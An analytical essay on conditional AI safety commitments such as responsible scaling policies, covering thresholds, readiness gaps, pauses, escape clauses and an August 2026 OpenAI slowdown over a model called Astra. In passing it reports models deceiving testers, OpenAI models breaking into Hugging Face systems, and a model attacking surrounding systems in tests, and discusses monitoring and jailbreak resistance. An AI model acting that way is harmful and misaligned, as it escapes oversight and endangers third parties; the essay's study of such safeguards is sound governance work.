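# Specifying AI safeguards in advance of the capabilities that trigger them

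## Conditional safety rules and the safeguards they presuppose

A conditional safety rule requires a developer to have specified safeguards in place if its AI system reaches a specified capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or doing an AI researcher's work unaided. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such promise in 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They add that these company documents served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

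A conditional safety rule specifies a safeguard before the triggering capability exists, and often before anybody has built the safeguard. Sometimes the capability arrives first, and the developer has a model to which the rule applies but lacks the protection the rule requires.

### The parts of a conditional rule

The form goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under it, a developer specifies how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, restated it in a 2024 primer on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In his version, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment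 or development if needed to have them ready in time.

In an example Karnofsky worked through at length, the trigger is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It may store the model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. In practice, a developer that cannot meet these conditions would probably have to pause development at the first signs that the trigger is near, until it can.

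The example contains all three parts of a conditional rule. The capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the requirement, here the weapons advice. The required safeguard is the security, deployment or alignment measure that the developer must then have. The default is what the rule prescribes or allows while that safeguard is missing. In Karnofsky's version the default is a halt, but not every rule states its default. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve frameworks contained deployment safeguards, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic, whose framework was one of those eight, dropped its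 commitment to pause in February 2026.

Developers usually describe the required safeguards by naming a level on a scale. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-3 is a stricter set of safeguards than ASL-2 and is for more capable models. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, has a separate scale for preventing the theft of model weights, which ranks protection by the attackers a system can probably thwart. It runs from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, through SL3, which is enough against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, to SL5, which is meant to thwart the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

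A level on a scale doesn't specify how a developer would convince others that its protection is sufficient. One way is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues for applying it to AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the term to training as well as deployment. That widens the default considerably, since the lack of a safety case could then hold up a model's training as well as its release.

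### Why people who disagreed about timing could accept the same rule

Much of the appeal of conditional rules came from leaving open the polarised question of whether catastrophic risks from AI are close. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky presented the weapons rule as a compromise. People who expect models to reach the threshold very soon can accept it because they would expect strong safeguards to follow soon too, while people who expect this to happen in the distant future, or never, can accept it because the developer will do little more than run tests in the meantime. Karnofsky himself was worried, and wrote in *We’re Not Ready* in October 2023 that transformative AI could come soon and that the world was not prepared for it. He also disclosed there that he is married to Anthropic's president and through that marriage has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

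He also expected practical benefits. People who design tests would know what they were testing for. A company could estimate when the dangerous capability would arrive and plan backward from that date to staff its security and safeguards teams. Regulators could watch companies try out the rules and later turn the workable ones into law.

The compromise can break down when a safeguard takes years to build. A sceptic can easily agree to a requirement that applies only if the capability appears. But if the safeguard has to be funded well before then, the sceptic is paying for protection against something she does not expect to happen. The two camps can therefore agree on the text of the rule and still disagree about what the developer should do this year.

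In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that a risk does not need a conditional rule if quick, cheap measures can remove it, since developers can take those measures once the risk looks plausible. He reserved conditional rules for safeguards that are very costly or that take "a lot of advance preparation (and even innovation)". His examples were models that users cannot trick into dangerous behaviour, strong protection of model weights, and assurance against AI systems that seek power for themselves. By this criterion, conditional rules cover the safeguards most likely to be late.

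A conditional rule assumes that the people writing it can name the right safeguard in advance and that somebody can build it in time. The people who wrote the early rules did not really check the second assumption. Karnofsky (2026) explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had derived the safeguards from abstract views of what would make the risk low, without asking what was achievable. He had expected companies to push back on impossible demands, and thought some demands that looked impossible might prove feasible. Protecting weights against states already looked unachievable to him if powerful AI came very soon, but he thought it was worth writing down as a shared goal because he hoped people would eventually find a way.

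At least one safeguard that nobody had when the rule requiring it was written has since become good enough for a developer to rely on. In 2024 Karnofsky described jailbreaks, the patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules, as an open problem that might not be solved on any particular schedule. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for content related to chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, believes it would not have reached this level of robustness without something much like its policy. However, he is judging a project he worked on, the protection covers only a few subjects, and he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

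### The readiness gap

The readiness gap is the time between when a model crosses a threshold and when the required safeguard works. It equals the month work on the safeguard starts, plus the build time in months, minus the month the model crosses the threshold. If the result is negative, the safeguard was ready early and there is no gap.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard takes 30 months to build and that a model crosses the threshold in month 18, or in month 9 if AI progress is faster.

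| Model crosses the threshold | Work on the safeguard starts | Safeguard works | Readiness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | Month 0 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Month 18 | Month 18, at the crossing | Month 48 | 30 months |
| Month 9 | Month 0 | Month 30 | 21 months |
| Month 9 | Month 9, at the crossing | Month 39 | 30 months |

A developer that waits for the crossing always faces a gap as long as the full build time, however fast AI progresses. One that starts early has a shorter gap in both scenarios, but its length depends on a forecast and grows by a month for every month sooner the crossing comes. The developer would have had to start a year before month 0 in the slower scenario, and 21 months before in the faster one, to have no gap.

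Real safeguards can take this long to build. RAND warned that some measures at its higher levels could take years, and advised organisations in a hurry to start on the slow ones while still completing the easier levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force, concentrates on the requirements with the longest lead times, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware, because no one can add these at short notice. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. In the table's terms, it is trying to get most of the 30-month build done before anyone knows the date of the crossing.

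According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability in February 2026 that within two years models would cross thresholds that staff understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve such protection in that time without pausing development or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Karnofsky was defending a decision to loosen the policy, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. But the task force has every reason to be hopeful, and its schedule also suggests that the protection could arrive late. If models crossed the thresholds in early 2028 and the safeguard arrived between then and the end of 2029, the gap would last anywhere from almost no time to nearly two years. An earlier crossing would lengthen it.

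The calculation also needs the date when a model crosses the threshold, which has proved hard to determine. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in the meantime. A company without a safeguard ready would have had to decide from the same ambiguous evidence whether its gap had begun.

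One partial remedy is a safety buffer. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic set its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of ability that worried it. It aimed for a margin of six times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) and planned to test at every fourfold increase. If the developer does stop when a test triggers, its model will still be below the dangerous level while it builds the safeguard, although the buffer doesn't speed up that work.

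### Unbuilt, undefined or unproven

Saying that a safeguard is "not ready" can mean quite different things, and the remedy depends on which of them is true.

Engineers already know how to build some safeguards that do not yet exist. They can list the parts, estimate the cost and draw up a schedule, as they can for a shielded building or a guarded data centre. The arithmetic in the table applies to these safeguards, and spending more or starting earlier will shorten the gap. Much of weight security falls into this category, although some components for the highest security levels still need development.

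Other safeguards are undefined. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail in its early policies but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to define them once it better understood what more capable models would be like. Nobody can estimate how long an undefined safeguard will take to build, so nobody can calculate a gap or say what work should start. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that, as a result, the company lost the urgency that had driven its work on ASL-3, the new goals were "daunting and abstract", and the choice seemed to be between long shots and ordinary incremental improvement. A safeguard can also be only partly defined. Some staff believed that the ASL-3 security standard covered sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, and others believed that it did not.

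The hardest situation to recognise is one where a safeguard exists but nobody can show that it works. A developer may have trained a model to behave well and set up monitoring around it, and these measures may already be fully effective without the developer having any way of knowing. If a team of testers fails to get past them, that is evidence, but only about what those testers could do in the time they had. Karnofsky judged in 2024 that the science of detecting and controlling AI systems that might pursue power for themselves was young, and that it was unclear how or when anyone could do this reliably.

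More testing at the end of development may not help much. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering tradition that produced safety cases, object that AI developers tend to assemble their safety cases just before releasing a model and to base them on having failed to find problems. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, rather than because test flights succeeded. If they are right, some of the evidence for a safety case has to come from the model's design and training. A developer that first thought about its safety case when a model reached the capability threshold would then be starting late, just as it would be if it waited until then to order a secure building.

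### What can happen while the safeguard is missing

If a model crosses the threshold before the required safeguard exists, the developer may stop. This is an implicit pause, because the rule doesn't order a halt but forbids continuing without a safeguard that nobody has. The developer may instead get a waiver, a lawful or self-granted release from the requirement. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer allowed for one in early voluntary commitments, an "escape clause" for cases where a rival that ignores such rules is close to building more capable models. Whoever wrote the rule may also redefine the threshold so that the model no longer counts as having crossed it. Or the developer may install a weaker safeguard and treat it as sufficient. A rule can specify the intended outcome as a default. If it doesn't, whoever has authority over the model at the time chooses, and under a voluntary framework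 that is the company that built it.

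## When a missing safeguard means a pause

An implicit pause follows from three premises:

1. The rule forbids the developer to go past the capability threshold without the required safeguard.
2. The safeguard will not exist by the time a model reaches the threshold.
3. No exception applies.

If all of these are true, some part of development or deployment has to stop until the safeguard is finished. The logic is hard to fault, but people can dispute the premises and what exactly has to stop.

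### The halt in two company policies

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that following its AI Safety Levels implied a commitment to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the safety procedures. "Scaling" meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

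Under the 2023 policy, if a test for the next level triggered before that level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study how dangerous the model was. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

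A company cannot sustain a pause if it runs out of money, so Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances to support one. Its partners would keep access to existing models, which had already passed their safety tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level introduces a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. The framework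 gives examples of safeguards for High, but for Critical, in all three areas it tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself), it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The halt in OpenAI's framework lasts until safeguards are "specified", which, read literally, means until OpenAI writes down what they must be. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so work still could not continue if the safeguards had been defined but not built. OpenAI did not expect to rely on the halt clause. It had no Critical models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one.

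### Training, internal use and release

Under both policies, what has to stop depends on which safeguard is missing. The ASL-3 rows below follow Anthropic's 2023 policy, and the High and Critical rows follow OpenAI's framework.

| Missing safeguard | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for ASL-3 weights | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Protection against misuse at ASL-3 | May continue | Stops | Stops |
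| Protection against misuse at High | May continue | May continue | Stops |
| Safeguards for Critical | Stops | Stops | Stops |

If a developer pauses only the release, its staff can keep training and using the model. This protects the public from people who would misuse the product, but a thief could still copy the weights, and the model could still do something unintended during a test. Stopping internal use as well reduces this danger further but is harder on the developer, which can no longer use its best model for its own research. Even if training stops, someone has to guard the existing weights.

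Training and internal use have also become harder to separate. Much of current models' training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding, so it acts while it learns, often with software tools and sometimes with a network connection. A rule that allows training but forbids use was clearer when training mostly meant predicting text.

### When the rule starts to bind

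A ban on crossing a capability threshold has no effect until someone accepts that a model has reached it. Developers used to check this by giving a model harder and harder tasks until it failed. By early 2025 that was getting difficult, as METR's policy director Chris Painter explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). His colleagues had tried to design AI research tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, and language models already did roughly as well on them as people do in their first two hours. He expected that developers would soon have to argue for safety based on their controls and monitoring instead of on what their models could not do.

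A developer in this position often can't tell whether its model has crossed the capability threshold, so it matters what the rule requires when the developer is unsure. Anthropic's 2023 policy favoured stopping in that case, because a triggered test paused training until analysis showed that the test had been wrong. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards when staff forecast that a model will reach Critical, but it requires a halt only once a model has the capability. An internal group of OpenAI leaders decides whether it does using "holistic judgment", and the company's top leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

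The company can also change the rule. Anthropic could amend its policy with its board's approval, after consulting a separate governance body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as it published the change before acting on it. So the first premise holds only for a company policy as it stands on a given day. The commitment still has some value, because a company that wants to continue instead of pausing has to change its promise in public.

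### Whether the safeguard will be late

In 2023, Anthropic warned that complying with the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, because developers generally could not yet give positive evidence that a model was safe. Painter also had doubts about the safeguards for AI that can automate AI research. A developer with such a system might need security against states, or else arguments about the model's alignment and control that "might not be technically possible even today".

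A small company may not have a safeguard ready in time even if engineers elsewhere know how to build it. Some companies at the frontier had fewer than 30 employees, and Painter had heard that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the entire team off research. Such a company would effectively be pausing to build the safeguard, whether or not its model had crossed a capability threshold.

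In other cases, the safeguard was not very late. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections were in place before the company knew whether its models needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to go from first suspecting that a model was Critical to announcing that its safeguards were good enough for release, although it was building on protections it had been strengthening since February.

However, both companies were judging their own work. For all but the simplest safeguards, deciding whether one exists involves judging how much protection is enough. A company that loses money every week it waits has a reason to decide that its existing safeguards are enough. The second premise can turn out false because the engineers worked quickly or because the company set a low standard, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

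### Exceptions that let development continue

The exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy was narrow. The company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. Anthropic added in a footnote that the dangers of other companies' language models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

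OpenAI's policy is more flexible. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is weak if the other developer has almost no safeguards. OpenAI could therefore end a pause because one careless company released such a system first.

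A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a softer provision. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not implement immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels until they were in place. This removes the implicit pause whenever a stopgap is good enough. That may be sensible, but it replaces a fairly checkable standard, having the listed measures in place, with the much vaguer one of acceptable risk.

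### Whether the pause is the purpose or a defect

In the 2023 debate over pausing AI, some people wanted an immediate halt to the development of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Others wanted a halt only once tests showed danger, and they valued conditional rules mainly because such rules imply a pause. They argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. They also thought it would be easier to get, because most people can agree not to build a system that is plainly very dangerous, and because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. A later pause might also last longer, they thought, because the will to stop would grow with the evidence.

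Supporters of an immediate halt could answer that it is simpler to explain, harder to game, and can't come too late. A low trigger reduces the risk of stopping too late but doesn't remove it, especially if the tests are as ambiguous as Anthropic found its biology tests to be. Whenever the halt comes, less careful developers who don't have to follow the same rule can use it to catch up.

The claim about research seems right only for some safeguards. Engineers don't need a dangerous model to construct a secure building, so they could have started years earlier, and a pause at the threshold only leaves an expensive model idle while they finish. But researchers seeking evidence that a model won't work against its developer can learn much more from models capable of doing so. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments ahead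 of other work, and it used smaller training runs to gather evidence before continuing with the largest. This is roughly what advocates of a conditional pause had hoped for, over a period of weeks.

Many critics doubted that such a pause would ever happen. Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training ASL-3 models, so it would be writing the conditions for its own pause when it already had a good idea of which ones it could meet. If the conditions proved impossible to meet, the company's leaders would have to choose between an indefinite halt and a new policy, and they would probably prefer a new policy. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in 2026 supports this criticism. OpenAI's slowdown is evidence against its strongest version, since the company did hold back its largest planned training run. But it did so partly because other OpenAI models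 had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it is unclear how much the framework would have achieved without that break-in.

The threat of a pause can also get safeguards built. Painter had seen companies hire more security and safety staff after making conditional commitments. Leaders otherwise tend to see model development as vital to the company and safety work as nice to have, but a commitment lets them see that a missing safeguard might delay their next model. If the rules work this way, an actual pause means that the threat failed to get the safeguard built in time. The threat has to be believable, though, and it weakens if staff think they can't build the safeguard however hard they work.

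In 2025 some advocates of a pause applied the same reasoning to the past. They imagined a rule written in 2020 that required developers to stop if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done such things in tests. The advocates argued that nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate, so developers should act as if they had adopted that rule and stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers have implemented them.

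This is a good argument against the habit of naming an alarming milestone and then, when a model reaches it without any disaster, naming another one further off. However, moving a milestone is sometimes right. A person writing in 2020 could not have known how much danger would come with a model that deceives people in a laboratory test, and if the danger turned out to be less than expected, the milestone was a poor one. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer moved a milestone because it learned something or because keeping the milestone was inconvenient. A developer could partly deal with this by publishing, before its next model reaches a milestone, what evidence would justify moving it. The proposed condition for ending the pause is also very demanding, because researchers would have to agree about the safeguards and have no deadline for doing so.

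### A probable crossing and a half-built safeguard

All of these difficulties came up together in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, described stricter security controls and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. The framework calls for a "halt" when a model has reached Critical, but OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached that level.

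OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes safeguards that were about half built on 18 August. The company had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned training run was on hold. Some Astra training and evaluation now met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other workloads were still waiting to move into more isolated environments. Automated monitors tracked the model's tool use, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity they monitored. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

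The written standard was not ready either. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework when it already had a model that might be Critical.

Should everything have stopped? One way to think about it is to take each activity separately. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *q* the probability that the existing protections fail during that activity if it does, *H* the harm that would follow and *C* the cost of delaying the activity. Then the developer should stop the activity if

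*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.8, and that *q* might be 0.02 for a test on a sealed machine and 0.3 for a training run with tools and a network connection. The chance of a harmful failure is then 1.6 percent for the test and 24 percent for the training run. A complete halt stops both despite this difference, including the tests that would show whether the model is dangerous and whether the safeguards work. On these numbers, OpenAI's approach, in which each workload could resume once it met the new requirements, looks better than a complete halt.

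But nobody had a reliable way to measure *q*, and OpenAI, which was estimating it, wanted to continue. OpenAI had also just been wrong about it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every training run that used tools. A strict halt doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of *q*, which is most useful just after an estimate has failed. A reasonable compromise would have been to allow only the work needed to test the model or finish the safeguards, and to have somebody outside the company decide which work qualified.

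OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past Astra's own refusals, although other layers of protection were in place. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but they come from the company's own tests, and good behaviour in a simulated environment doesn't establish what the model would do in a real one.

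OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stricter isolation and encryption of its saved weights, according to the company's *Safety overview*. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

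## When the requirement is waived or rewritten instead

OpenAI's slowdown was short because it finished enough of its safeguards within weeks. A developer that can't finish its safeguards and doesn't want to stop has four ways to continue without openly breaking its own rule.

A developer may use an escape clause written into the rule in advance. If the stated condition holds, for example that a reckless competitor is about to take the lead, the requirement lapses without any change to the text. The developer may instead amend the rule before a model crosses the threshold, so that it breaks no requirement when the model does cross. It may determine that its model has not crossed the threshold. Or it may make a marginal-risk argument, conceding that the model is dangerous but maintaining that it adds little danger, given the models others already have or will soon have.

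These four differ in how much the developer has to admit. A developer that uses an escape clause normally has to announce that it is falling below its own standard. One that amends the rule has to admit that the old standard was mistaken or impractical, and one that makes a marginal-risk argument has to acknowledge that systems like its own are putting people at risk. A developer that finds its model below the threshold admits nothing, and outsiders may not notice that it made a decision. The four also overlap, since escape clauses about competitors usually rest on a marginal-risk argument.

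Anthropic's policy has supplied examples of all four since 2024, and the company has published every version of it.

### How the exceptions grew, 2024 to 2025

The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. As Williams and Freund note, the second version, which took effect in October 2024, had a broader clause, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under this clause, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would be adding only a small risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government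 to regulate.

The competitor could now be an ordinary company that was slightly ahead and had weaker protections, not only a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The clause also set no minimum for Anthropic's safeguards.

The same version relaxed some requirements that Anthropic had just failed to meet, although the lapses were small and the reasons for the changes were decent. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. It also disclosed that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer, and it stopped requiring a buffer of a fixed size because nobody could calculate a reliable one.

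A more important amendment, in March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. Less than two months later, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The March version described some higher thresholds in more detail, but it left the ASL-4 safeguards largely undefined, and Anthropic no longer had a deadline for defining the next level's tests.

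In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped that commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons.

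The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. In biology, however, inconclusive test results left its models in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic applied its own ASL-3 protections as a precaution, but the results were weak grounds for asking anyone else to do the same. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after activating those protections, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

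Governments had also moved slowly. In its early policy, Anthropic had left the hardest safeguards for later, when it expected the world to see the danger and governments to help. By 2026 several laws required developers to publish safety frameworks, but American federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and nobody was offering that help.

The third reason was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security is "currently not possible". The example slightly overstates the case, because the security standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation for the industry was roughly SL4. But Karnofsky's doubts applied to any reliable protection against state-backed attackers.

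Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

The three reasons rest on an argument about collective action, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out in its introduction. The argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. This justifies continuing only if competitors are also unwilling to slow down, the pause would last long enough for the developer to lose its position, and the developer's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its contribution to the race increases it. The last condition is the hardest to check, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it. The company also wrote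 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
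|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security of roughly SL4 |
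| Carrying out serious sabotage from a highly trusted position | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and better testing of safeguards | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI itself, with security of roughly SL4 |

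Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation itself for known weapons and for sabotage, although it gives no guarantee. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research. The rewrite therefore matters most where the recommendation calls for resisting attackers with a state's resources.

The recommendations no longer use safety levels. Anthropic concluded that listing controls for future models was "overly rigid", so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, without specifying the methods. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

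An appendix sets out when Anthropic will hold itself to more than its own plan:

- If it has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
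- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

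None of these makes Anthropic delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Williams and Freund say the change reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

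This reversal matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Without evidence, the old clause kept the strong safeguards in place, but now the company follows its own plan. Companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models or internal security, so such evidence is usually lacking. Karnofsky accepted that the appendix mostly signals intentions. He argued that a promise to pause without proof of competitors' conduct could force the company to make a very large sacrifice that nobody thought wise.

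### When marginal risk carries the decision

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it is continuing. If it decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it justifies continuing partly by marginal risk, Anthropic must also use the report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it too.

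Marginal-risk reasoning is much better suited to misuse than to accidents. Suppose an attacker wants help with a weapon and five companies offer models that would give it. If one company withdraws, the attacker uses another model and the risk hardly changes. Each company can truthfully claim to add almost no risk, although together they create all of it. But suppose each of the five has an independent 5 percent chance per year of disastrously losing control of a model. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 23 percent, and it falls to about 19 percent if one company stops. That company was adding about four percentage points of risk, almost as much as it would have added if the other four didn't exist.

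A competitor's model without safeguards may be a fair reason to relax filters on similar information, but it is a poor reason to relax controls on an AI system that might act against its developer. Anthropic's policy doesn't draw this distinction, but the board and the trust could when they decide whether to approve a report.

### Why costly requirements discourage a company from declaring a crossing

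Karnofsky also objected that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund describe this as a perverse incentive.

Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Declaring it costs the company *D*. Saying nothing costs *R*, in lost reputation or liability, but only if the model turns out to have crossed. A company that considered only its own costs would declare a crossing when

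*p* × *R* > *D*, or in other words when *p* > *D*/*R*.

If *R* is 100 and declaring costs 10 because it only requires a report, the company declares once it is 10 percent sure. If declaring costs 90 because it requires a long halt, the company waits until it is 90 percent sure. A harsh requirement can therefore delay when the public learns of the danger.

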